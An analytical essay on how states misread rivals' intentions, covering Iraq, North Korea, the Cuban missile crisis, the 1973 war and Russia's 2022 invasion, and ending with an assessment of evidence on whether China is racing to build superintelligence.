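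The cost of the war strongly supports Lake's argument. Mearsheimer and Walt predicted in February 2003 that overthrowing Saddam would cost at least $50 billion to $100 billion, and much more if the United States had to occupy Iraq for years. American troops stayed until 2011. In the example above, a government that puts the cost at 50 when it is really 300 will attack on much weaker evidence than it should.

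Washington could also have waited for better evidence. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March. Pollack had dismissed ElBaradei's earlier assurances because the agency had been wrong about Iraq before.

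## How outsiders misread North Korea

While the United States prepared to invade Iraq, North Korea openly did things that Washington only suspected Saddam of doing. It expelled the inspectors monitoring its nuclear reactors in December 2002, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Bush administration responded with diplomacy, despite its new doctrine of striking hostile regimes first. Record (2003) observed in *The Bush Doctrine and War with Iraq* that nobody was talking about war with North Korea. Yet its nuclear programme was far more advanced than Iraq's, and he thought its ruler, Kim Jong Il, was if anything less predictable than Saddam.

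One family has ruled North Korea since it was founded in 1948: Kim Il Sung until 1994, his son Kim Jong Il until 2011, and then his grandson Kim Jong Un. The North invaded South Korea in 1950, and the war ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty. Since then American officials and scholars have variously called the Kims mad and expected their government to collapse or to attack. No North Korean archive has opened, so outsiders have to test these claims against events.

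### The image of a mad regime

An official at the American embassy in Seoul said in 1992, "Why would North Korea attack? Because Kim Il-Sung is not rational." *The Debate over North Korea* (Cha and Kang, 2004) collects stronger language from journalists, including a Washington Post columnist's "radioactive lunatic" and a Newsweek cover that called Kim Jong Il "Dr. Evil". This image strengthened the case for spending on missile defence and against any deal. One congressman argued that aid encouraged "these crazy people" to think Americans were weaklings, but watching for weakness and exploiting it requires calculation.

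Denny Roy criticized this view early on, in *North Korea and the "Madman" theory* (1994). In a later article, written after North Korea's first two nuclear tests, Roy considered whether Kim Jong Il needed constant near-war to keep support at home. He found it more plausible that provocations helped deter much stronger enemies and extract payments and concessions from them. A slight reputation for madness might even help with this, since McManus found that it helped weaker challengers.

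In *Bad, mad, sad or rational actor?* (2000), Smith pointed out that people who called North Korea mad often called it evil as well, which implies that its leaders knew what they were doing. David Kang made a more detailed case against the charge of madness in *International Relations Theory and the Second Korean War* (2003). He wrote that the evidence for it consisted of things like hairstyles and a taste for Western films, and that Kim Il Sung and his son Kim Jong Il had both kept power through upheavals that might have toppled less capable rulers. Kang also objected that irrationality can explain anything a government does, so no event could prove the claim wrong.

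Keeping power is good evidence that a ruler is skilled at domestic politics, but weaker evidence that he judges other countries well. Saddam Hussein also kept power for decades, yet he disastrously misread the United States.

### Forecasts of collapse

In the 1990s North Korea lost its Soviet patron, its founder died, and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, told Congress in 1996 that the only uncertainty was how and when the country would disintegrate. John Deutch, the director of the CIA, expected an invasion, a collapse or a peaceful settlement within about three years.

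Anyone who believed this had little reason to offer the government a lasting bargain. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze the reactors that could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, progress towards normal relations, and two power reactors less suited to making weapons. Wade Huntley and Timothy Savage, whom Kang quotes, thought American delays gave North Korea's leaders the impression that the deal was meant to manage their departure from power.

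Kim Jong Il died in office in 2011, and his son Kim Jong Un succeeded him. Forecasts of trouble continued. 38 North's *In Deep Denial on North Korea* (2012) criticised Victor Cha for predicting a major regime crisis under the forty-fifth American president, who turned out to be Donald Trump. Kim Jong Un was still in power when Trump's first term ended.

The forecasts of collapse may have been reasonable, since the government might have fallen without foreign help. Food aid arrived during the famine, and by one estimate that Cha cites, China provided 70 to 90 per cent of the outside supplies the country relied on. But waiting for the government to fall gave it time to build weapons, and it tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

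### Whether decline makes war rational

In *Is There Still a Rational North Korean Option for War?* (1998), Cha argued that the danger came from circumstances in which a failing North Korean government could see war as rational even if it could not win. Suppose Kim Jong Il cared only about staying in power and gave himself a 10 per cent chance of surviving a war. He would keep the peace if he thought his chance of surviving in peacetime was 60 per cent, but he would do better to attack if hunger and sanctions cut that chance to 5 per cent.

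Kang disputes both estimates. He thinks North Korean leaders knew that war would be suicide, because they had watched American air power in Iraq and Kosovo and knew the state of their own forces, whose pilots flew about once a month. Surviving in peace looked possible, since the governments of Cuba and Libya had outlasted decades of American hostility. A government that was seeking foreign investors and opening relations with Australia, Italy and Canada did not seem to expect its own end.

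Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him. North Korean officials said publicly that disarming had left Libya open to attack. A ruler who believes this may still expect to survive in peacetime, but only if he keeps his weapons.

Kang also lists occasions when scholars expected an invasion, including military coups in Seoul in 1961 and 1980, the assassination of South Korea's president in 1979 and the nuclear crisis of 1992 to 1994. The North's economy went from about three-quarters the size of the South's in 1960 to half in 1970 and about a twentieth by 2000. Kang asks why a country that had not attacked when it was nearly level would do so when it was far behind. This record counts against the idea that decline by itself leads to war. It is weaker evidence against Cha, who recommended conditional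 engagement to give Pyongyang something to lose, because North Korea received a good deal of engagement in those years.

The same disagreement could arise over China if it fell far behind in AI. If Cha is right, the size of an American lead would matter less than whether Chinese leaders thought they could tolerate it.

### Attacks short of war

Cha and Kang agree that threats have kept North Korea from invading. Cha adds that North Korea starts limited but serious crises to improve its bargaining position, which he considers risky but rational for a country with little else to offer. Kang wrote in 2003 that the country's terrorism had ended in 1987 and that its attempts at military subversion had ended by the late 1980s.

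Events in 2010 supported Cha. In March an explosion sank a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but Pyongyang denied responsibility. In November North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. Brookings' *Deterring North Korean Provocations* accordingly treats invasion as something the United States and South Korea have deterred, and turns to the smaller attacks they have failed to deter.

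Neither attack led to a wider war, so Kim Jong Il may have judged correctly how much he could get away with. But a leader can be rational and still take risks that depend on other people's restraint, as Kim did. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, later wrote that Washington had worked to talk Seoul out of a much larger retaliation for the shelling.

### The secret enrichment programme

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second way to make material for bombs. The evidence included purchases of high-strength aluminium and a trade of North Korean missiles for Pakistani centrifuge technology. The North Koreans called this a fabrication, consulted overnight and then, by the American account, said they were entitled to such a programme. The United States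 and its partners stopped shipping fuel oil to North Korea, and North Korea restarted its reactor.

Cha and Kang drew opposite conclusions from the episode, although each described a government that weighs costs and benefits.

| | Kang | Cha |
|---|---|---|
| Why North Korea cheated | It feared the United States, which had not kept its own promises | It had never given up its hostile aims |
| American conduct | The reactors were four years late, and Washington gave no formal assurance against nuclear attack | Washington was slow to carry out the deal, which is less serious than secretly breaking it |
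| Whether it needed a bomb for deterrence | Yes, because it thought that Americans considered it defenceless | No, because its artillery could hit Seoul within a minute |
| Policy | Negotiate a non-aggression pact | No talks until it dismantles the programme, and isolation if it refuses |

Cha was right that the programme was more than a bargaining chip. Kang had written that North Korea would have built nuclear weapons long ago if it really wanted them, but two years later it tested one. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. But Cha went too far in saying that the breach removed all uncertainty about North Korea's intentions. The breach showed that the government would cheat, which a frightened government might do as readily as an ambitious one. The invasion of Iraq also gave Pyongyang a reason to want a weapon that could threaten the American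 mainland, which its artillery aimed at Seoul could not do.

Cha's new policy was in tension with his old one. In 1998 he had warned that containment and isolation would give the North more reason to strike first. In 2002, in *Hawk Engagement and Preventive Defense on the Korean Peninsula*, he had recommended combining containment with engagement. By 2004 he accepted isolation as the option least likely to provoke war once engagement had failed. He still thought Pyongyang's decisions were calculated, but he had changed his mind about its goals.

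Inspection corrected an American mistake about North Korea. In 1998 Washington suspected that the country was building a secret underground nuclear site, but American inspectors who went there the next year found no reactor or reprocessing plant, as Smith notes. North Korea also kept its reactors frozen for the eight years that inspectors were present to monitor them, but it enriched uranium where they had no access. An AI agreement that covered only known data centres could similarly miss work done elsewhere.

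### The crisis of 2017

In July 2017 North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles, and in September it tested by far its most powerful nuclear device. Trump threatened "fire and fury" and called Kim Jong Un a madman. Other American politicians also questioned his sanity, according to PBS's *Kim Jong Un is dangerous and unpredictable but not a madman*.

Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wrote that the United States could tolerate North Korean nuclear weapons as it had tolerated Soviet ones. H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, disagreed. In an interview quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *McMaster Rips Susan Rice for Suggesting U.S. 'Tolerate' Nuclear Weapons*, he asked how "classical deterrence theory" applied to a regime like North Korea's, citing its brutality to its own people, its threats to its neighbours and its potential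 to attack the United States.

The National Interest's *Understanding the Case for a Strike on North Korea* called it a fallacy to infer irrationality from brutality. Stalin and Mao killed far more of their own people than Kim has, and American deterrence worked on both. In other statements, McMaster treated Kim as a calculating opponent. WHYY's *Trump national security adviser stresses North Korea threat* reported that he wanted enough pressure to make Kim and his circle "conclude it is in their interest to denuclearize". According to CNAS's *The Cataclysm That Would Follow a 'Bloody Nose' Strike in North Korea* (2018), he also believed that Kim wanted long-range missiles to keep American forces away while the North conquered the South.

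That last argument is much stronger than the claim that Kim was mad. Kim might reason that no president would risk Los Angeles to save Seoul, and his grandfather had already tried to unify Korea by force. The former diplomat James Jeffrey defended McMaster on these grounds and suggested that war now might be the "least bad" choice, as Pollack had said about Iraq.

Some officials favoured a limited "bloody nose" strike on North Korea to show American resolve. Cha, the White House's choice for ambassador to South Korea, opposed it, and The Korea Times (2018) linked the withdrawal of his nomination to this disagreement. In *Giving North Korea a ‘bloody nose’ carries a huge risk to Americans* (2018), Cha asked how people who believed Kim could not be deterred could expect a strike to deter him.

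The CIA's analysts saw Kim differently. In October 2017 Yong Suk Lee, a senior official in the agency's Korea Mission Center, told a conference in Washington that Kim wanted to rule for a long time and die in his own bed, and was unlikely to wake up one day and attack Los Angeles. The next year, in *Ex-CIA analysts explain why a bloody nose policy on North Korea would backfire*, Pak, Terry and Klingner opposed a preventive strike and cited an estimate of 30,000 to 300,000 deaths in the first days of fighting. They favoured tighter sanctions and a clear threat of overwhelming retaliation if Kim attacked.

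A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment explains why using nuclear weapons first could be rational for Kim even though he wants to survive. If the United States invaded, he might use a nuclear weapon against the invading forces and then threaten an American city to stop Washington from retaliating. On this view, the danger would be greatest if Kim believed an invasion had begun, whether or not he was right.

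In August 2017 Kim put off a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, and in November he declared his nuclear force complete. By March 2018 he had agreed to meet Trump. Supporters of pressure credited sanctions and threats for the change. He may equally have turned to diplomacy because he had tested the missiles he wanted, and no available record shows which reason mattered more to him.

### Summits and a nuclear law

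Kim and Trump met in Singapore in June 2018 and signed a general commitment to denuclearisation. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for relief from the most important sanctions. Trump wanted more, and the talks ended without a deal. They met again briefly at the Korean border that June. The Hanoi offer gives some support to Kang's view that Pyongyang would trade parts of its programme, but Kim never offered all of it. Washington also never offered a guarantee that Kim had reason to trust, so the summits did not show whether he would have disarmed in return for one.

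In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on the use of nuclear weapons, and Kim called the country's nuclear status irreversible. The law allows nuclear use if an attack on the leadership or on important military targets has begun or seems imminent. It also calls for an automatic strike if an enemy endangers the command system. This makes sense for a ruler who fears assassination, because killing him would no longer prevent retaliation. Dead Hand had appealed to some Soviet officers for the same reason, though others had thought it too dangerous.

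South Korea's plans give Kim reason to fear for the North's survival. In October 2023 its defence minister promised to punish any provocation "immediately, strongly, and until the end", according to CSIS's *South Korea’s Offensive Military Strategy and Its Dilemma*. Each government is trying to deter the other, and they have made misreading an alarm more dangerous. The Quincy Institute recommends defences that would stop an attack without adding to the North's fear.

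Around the turn of 2024, Kim declared that unification with the South was no longer feasible and closed the organisations that dealt with it. He also told his forces to prepare to occupy the South if war broke out, so the change can be read as evidence for or against McMaster's view of his aims.

His position then improved. He signed a defence treaty with Russia in 2024 and sent troops to fight Ukraine. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran had no bomb, and Kim could take the attack as further proof that he needed his own. That September he said he would talk if Washington stopped demanding that he disarm. Trump offered to meet him while visiting South Korea in October, but no meeting took place.

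In 2026 Cha changed his advice again. The Korea Times (2026) reports that he now favours a "cold peace" that would include arms control, crisis communication and limits on missile production, without requiring North Korea to disarm first. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Victor Cha, a North Korea Dove*, he also wants South Korea to tone down its plans for pre-emptive strikes. Three years earlier, in The Korea Times' *US expert redoubles calls for sturdier deterrence against NK ICBM threats* (2023), he had urged Washington to signal that it might strike first. His stated reason for the change was that three decades of trying to disarm North Korea had failed, which did not require him to decide that Kim had become saner.

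### What a long peace can prove

Kang argues that there has been no second Korean war because "deterrence works". The peace since 1953 is good evidence against the view that the regime would attack whatever the consequences, but much weaker evidence about why it held back. Kang notes that in the 1960s neither Moscow nor Beijing would risk a war in Korea. In April 1975 Kim Il Sung declared in Beijing that in a war the North would lose only the demarcation line and would gain unification, but China gave him no encouragement. Kim's allies may therefore have restrained him as much as his enemies did.

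The absence of war is also stronger evidence against a very reckless government than against a moderately dangerous one. If North Korea had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war each year, the chance of 73 years without one would be only about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be 48 per cent, so the record is only weak evidence against that level of danger. Even 1 per cent a year would be alarming for a nuclear power.

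Those figures combine the records of three rulers, and Kim Jong Un has been in power for only about 15 years. A leader with a 5 per cent chance of starting a war each year would have a 46 per cent chance of starting none in 15 years. Cohen (2017) adds that a state's behaviour may change once it can hit its main adversary with nuclear weapons, which Kim's father and grandfather never could. JURIST's *North Korea Is Not Venezuela* (2026) argues that nobody can derive a meaningful probability of nuclear war without comparable past crises.

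Better evidence would have to come from inside the government. Cohen calls evidence of North Korean leaders' beliefs "elusive", and had to rely on evidence from other nuclear powers and on experiments with Americans. Outsiders do not have minutes of the overnight discussion in October 2002, the orders for the attacks of 2010, or a record of what Kim's advisers told him about Trump's threats. A paper for the Korea Economic Institute (2006) warned against treating North Korea as a single rational actor, because its policy largely reflected one man's preferences. Saddam's officials misled him out of fear, and outsiders do not know how much bad news Kim's officials dare to give him.

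## Rivals who were judged too cautious

In the Soviet, Iraqi and North Korean cases, outsiders mostly exaggerated a rival's strength, ambition or recklessness. Governments have also underestimated how much risk a rival would take. The Soviet deployment of missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 all surprised analysts who had thought the risks too great for a sensible leader.

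### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships were carrying large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They accepted that medium-range missiles on the island would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and might provoke the invasion Moscow was trying to prevent. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

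Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, later defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they relied on the caution Soviet leaders had shown in earlier crises. They also assumed that Moscow knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. They were wrong, he wrote, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

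The analysts had little evidence of missiles to discount. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports, among more than a thousand, that might have pointed to strategic missiles. Kent thought at most three of them should have caused alarm, and none had arrived by 19 September. But the analysts rejected the view of their own director, John McCone, who had told senior officials on 10 August that he expected the Soviets to take the risk.

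Michael Douglas Smith (2007) is less forgiving in *The Perils of Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal. He argues that nobody tested the assumption that Moscow understood American anger. The Soviet leader the analysts imagined was, in Smith's words, a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor". The real Khrushchev expected the missiles, once working, to deter the Americans from doing anything about them. Kent had speculated that Khrushchev thought American resolve was weakening, but Smith cites later historical work which found that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba.

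The estimate was therefore largely right about Khrushchev's aim but wrong about the risks he would take to achieve it. Although he was mainly seeking security, he brought the world close to nuclear war.

Kent felt partly vindicated by the outcome. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, so the analysts had understood the likely American reaction better than he had. But a forecast of what Khrushchev would do had to start from his beliefs, including the false ones.

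### Egypt's limited war

After Israel's crushing victory in 1967, its military intelligence branch came to believe that Egypt would not attack again until it had enough air power to paralyse Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry into the 1973 war, called this "the conception". Brookings' *The fog of certainty* describes it more broadly as the view that Arab states would not start a war they could not win.

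The belief had a factual basis, because a well-placed Egyptian source had told Israel that President Anwar Sadat was waiting for better aircraft and missiles. But in late 1972 Sadat decided not to wait for them. His new plan was to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and use the shock to restart diplomacy over the territory Egypt had lost. He could do that without defeating the Israeli air force.

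Israeli intelligence received many warnings in the days before the attack. The Egyptian and Syrian forces at the front were larger than ever before, but analysts interpreted the Syrian build-up as a defensive deployment and the Egyptian one as an exercise. According to testimony in The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*, a similar Egyptian build-up in May had made this one easier to dismiss. On 5 October, the intelligence branch still gave war a "low probability", or even "lower than low".

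At about 4.30 the next morning the branch's director, Eliyahu Ze'ira, warned that war would begin at six that evening. It began at around two in the afternoon, before Israel could mobilise its reserves properly. Ze'ira had promised that he could always give enough notice to call up the reserves, so the army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without them. Israel eventually stopped the invasion but lost many soldiers.

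Some writers dispute the commission's explanation. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, whose work The Wilson Quarterly (2014) summarises, blames Israeli leaders' faith in a secret means of gathering intelligence. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* denies that the conception caused the initial failure. It also questions the commission's independence, because one member had asked about a cabinet post under the prime minister, Golda Meir, hours before he agreed to serve.

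Bar-Joseph's explanation is compatible with much of the commission's, since Ze'ira's promise depended on good intelligence. The misreading of Egypt did so much damage partly because the army had not prepared for its forecasters to be wrong.

### The invasion of Ukraine

By February 2022 Russia had about 150,000 troops near Ukraine. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed prominent forecasts from the preceding months and found that most experts, like Driedger and Polianskii themselves, had considered a full-scale invasion unlikely. The experts usually reasoned that sanctions, a long occupation and discontent at home would do too much harm to a ruler who wanted to stay in power.

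The experts were right that Russia would suffer heavily, but President Vladimir Putin was more willing to take risks than they supposed. Driedger and Polianskii find that this willingness had grown with each operation since the mid-2000s. Putin also seems to have been overconfident. Officials increasingly told him what they thought he wanted to hear, and he doubted that Europe would react forcefully while energy prices were high. He had some grounds for this, since Western sanctions after 2014 had largely spared Russian oil and gas. Russia even left large reserves in Western institutions, where governments promptly froze them.

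Scholars disagree about whether Putin's decision to invade Ukraine was rational. CSIS's *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* argues that it was a reasonable gamble given what was known at the time. Driedger and Polianskii in effect reply that the Russian government had plenty of information pointing to heavy losses. Putin could have been instrumentally rational if he acted sensibly on a distorted picture of the situation. He would do worse on Mearsheimer and Rosato's test, which requires genuine debate, because Western officials say some of his security advisers were startled to learn his views.

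NATO allies disagreed about whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For *Blinded by Bias* (2025), Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues interviewed 44 senior officials from NATO and five of its members. They count ten allies that thought an invasion likely, including the United States, Britain, Poland and the Baltic states, and twelve that thought it unlikely until very late, including France and Germany. One French diplomat told them that the mistake was "to think that our rationality was exactly the same as Putin's". The United States warned Putin that an invasion would cost Russia 10 per cent of its GDP, but he cared more about controlling Ukraine.

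Many Western officials treated Putin's July 2021 essay on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians as rhetoric rather than as evidence of how much he wanted control of Ukraine. When Russia demanded sweeping security guarantees that December, they took the demands as an opening bid in negotiations.

Other motives encouraged this disbelief. German industry depended on Russian gas, and a Dutch officer admitted that his colleagues had not wanted a war to happen. In a preface to the study, the historian Beatrice Heuser adds that continental governments distrusted American and British intelligence because it had exaggerated the threat from Iraq.

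Ignorance of Russia cannot fully explain the failure to expect its invasion of Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict With Ukraine Would Never Happen* (2022) notes that most experts inside Russia also thought an invasion extremely unlikely. Three days before the invasion, Ukraine's defence minister denied that an attack was imminent, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. These people knew Russia well, but few of them can have known what Putin believed about his chances.

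American and British intelligence services did better mainly because they had evidence of what Russia was doing. By October 2021 American agencies had detailed information about Russian war plans. British officials noticed that some units had not gone home after a big exercise and had kept large stocks of ammunition. Satellite images showed that the support units needed for an invasion were arriving, and in the last weeks Russia moved blood supplies towards the border. British diplomats found their Russian counterparts uninterested in negotiating. This evidence made an invasion look likely whether or not it was wise.

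Even so, the belief that an invasion would be unwise persisted. On 17 February, a week before it began, three of the British prime minister's four closest advisers still thought Putin was bluffing. Analysts who underestimated Putin's willingness to fight could also overestimate his ability to win. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* finds that experts greatly overestimated the Russian army's strength and expected a quick victory, which discouraged governments from arming Ukraine.

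### A rational rival with the analyst's beliefs

Analysts in all three cases expected the opponent to choose rationally, but they assumed it shared some of their own goals, information or estimates of the odds. Team B accused the CIA of this mistake, which is called mirror-imaging. Team B was right to warn against it, even though it misjudged Brezhnev.

| Case | What analysts assumed | What the leader seems to have thought |
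|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Moscow knew that missiles might provoke an American attack | Working missiles would prevent an attack |
| Egypt, 1973 | A war was worth starting only with a good chance of military victory | A limited success would be enough to restart diplomacy |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Sanctions and resistance would make an invasion too damaging | Ukraine was worth a great deal, and the resistance and sanctions would be bearable |

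Suppose a leader would gain 100 if a gamble succeeded and lose 100 if it failed. An analyst who sees a 25 per cent chance of success calculates an expected result of −50 and predicts restraint. The leader, who sees a 75 per cent chance, expects +50 and goes ahead. Both calculations are correct, and the analyst's estimate of the odds may well be more accurate.

Mirror-imaging is different from trusting an opponent. Meselson at first believed Soviet denials about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, whereas Israel did not trust Egypt and Kent's analysts regarded Moscow as hostile. An analyst who mirror-images may disbelieve everything a government says and still conclude that it will not attack because an attack would be too foolish. Inspections can expose a lie about a laboratory or a missile base, but they cannot show how a leader weighs risks.

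Assuming that a rival shares one's beliefs can also make the rival look more dangerous than it is. An American who is convinced that superintelligence will decide who rules the world may assume that China's leaders agree and must be racing to build it. Another American, who fears losing control of AI, may assume that those leaders share this fear and will hold back. Either forecast could be right, but each depends on a belief that Chinese leaders may not hold.

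Mirror-imaging is a weak explanation in one respect, because people usually diagnose it after a forecast has failed. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee* calls it the classic fault in Britain's judgement in 1968 that Soviet intervention in Czechoslovakia was unlikely. If the Soviet Union had not invaded that August, the same reasoning would have seemed sensible. Kent claimed that similar assumptions had produced correct forecasts in hundreds of cases.

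### Why famous failures give no rate of error

The 1962, 1973 and 2022 forecasts are well known because they were wrong, as are the claims of a missile gap and of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. These cases show that intelligent people with access to secrets can underestimate or overestimate the threat from a rival, but they don't show which error is more common or how often analysts are right.

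Suppose that 1,000 tense moments between rivals lead to 20 attacks, and that an analyst calls an attack unlikely every time. The analyst is right 98 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't reflect the harm done to the countries attacked. A historian who studied only the 20 attacks would find that the analyst had been wrong about every one, and would miss the 980 correct forecasts.

A study by FFI, Norway's defence research institute, comes closer to measuring accuracy because it counts correct predictions as well as wrong ones. It collected 173 predictions about the war in Ukraine by ten experts whom the Norwegian media often quoted. The experts correctly identified the most likely outcome in 81 per cent of cases, but they did significantly worse on whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion. The study covers one war and a few commentators in one country, so it cannot give an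 error rate for governments.

Results also depend on the question asked. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* reports a poll of international relations scholars that opened in December 2021. About 56 per cent expected Russia to use force against Ukraine's army or in new parts of the country within a year, 20 per cent did not, and the rest did not know. The 56 per cent did not necessarily foresee a full-scale invasion, because the poll did not ask about one and a scholar who expected a small border operation could have answered yes. Driedger and Polianskii looked for the most prominent English-language forecasts rather than drawing a systematic sample.

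None of these studies counts how often states overestimate and underestimate hostile intent across many crises. Such a count would need to include quiet years as well as wars, and would require records of what each government privately predicted and what its rival intended. Those records are rare, and their absence probably hides overestimates more than underestimates, because an invasion exposes an underestimate within hours. An overestimate can last for decades, since the people who made it can say that their warnings deterred an attack by making the country stronger.

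## What is known of Chinese aims in advanced AI

China's leaders could be trying to reach superintelligence first, modernise the economy, protect themselves from a hostile United States, or do all three. Outsiders have no record of their private discussions of AI, so the evidence consists of speeches, plans, budgets, data centres and products. Any one item helps to identify an aim only if it would probably look different under another aim.

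| | Racing to superintelligence | Seeking industrial strength | Seeking security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public plans | Superintelligence as a national goal, unless the project is secret | AI in factories, hospitals and offices | Chips and software that no rival can cut off |
| Money | Mostly for a few huge computing projects | Spread over many industries | Mostly for domestic suppliers and defence |
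| Chips and researchers | Gathered in one or two projects | Spread among companies and provinces | Some set aside for the army and essential services |
| Best models | Kept secret | Sold or given away to win users | Kept secret if they have military uses |
| Limits on development | Refused, or accepted only for show | Accepted if ordinary products can continue | Accepted if they also bind the United States |

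Many measures would fit all three columns. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, makes a similar point in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He says some people will want their country to win a race to AGI, while others who think AGI is a fantasy will support some of the same actions to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the chapter at length.

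### Where the story of a Chinese race came from

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of two countries racing for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and people in China mostly describe competition in AI in other terms. In this account, the race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as power brokers. Liu presents much of the research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales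 pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

This history explains how Americans could come to believe that China is racing without good evidence, but a company that profits from a warning may still be right. The case that China is not racing also rests on fewer independent sources than it seems. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wants more cooperation with China, wrote or co-wrote several of the main works, and Rendall and colleagues rely on them. The claim has to be checked against what different people in China say and do.

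### The leadership

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Xi clearly wanted China to lead in AI years before ChatGPT appeared, but his motive may have been better factories or less dependence on foreign suppliers.

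The Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making group, first mentioned AGI in spring 2023. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, examines that statement in an imaginary debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI, since everyone in the field was talking about it. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A couple of months after the meeting, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, referred to it and explained the term as AI that can do many kinds of task. The Skeptic's argument is stronger, because Party media regularly clarify new policy phrases in this way.

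Later plans were no more ambitious. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. The only commitment on AGI in the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 is to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough to reach it.

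A secret programme would not appear in any of these plans, just as the Manhattan Project did not appear in American ones. The plans are much better evidence against a national mobilisation than against a secret programme, because Beijing uses published priorities to steer provinces, banks and companies. Xi has praised the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite under Mao, but ChinaTalk found no sign that he had started anything similar for AGI. Rendall and colleagues write that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

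Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. In July 2026 Xi committed to open source in a speech that ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* called his biggest on AI so far. A leader who expected one model to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to encourage companies to give such models away. However, openness also suits a country that is behind, since it wins foreign users and goodwill, and Xi could end it if China took the lead. ChinaTalk's hosts discussed whether the commitment would last, and one of their three scenarios for Chinese AI was full nationalisation.

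### The ministries and state banks

After the Politburo's statement, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included AGI in a funding round. The AGI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that train AI, by 2025. American companies were then building clusters about a hundred times as large. The ministry put AGI in the same category as the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who think of AI this way expect it to transform the economy over many years and through many users.

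Regulators have also slowed companies down. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. The Skeptic takes this as a sign that Beijing puts control and social stability above speed. But requiring a licence to release a chatbot does not limit the training of a more powerful system, so the delay is better evidence against a race for customers than against a race for superintelligence.

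Many of China's safety measures are also compatible with trying to win a race to advanced AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to work on an AI law, a national AI safety association launched in February 2025 and an action plan for global AI governance. These steps make cooperation easier, but the United States had an AI safety institute while its leaders talked about winning.

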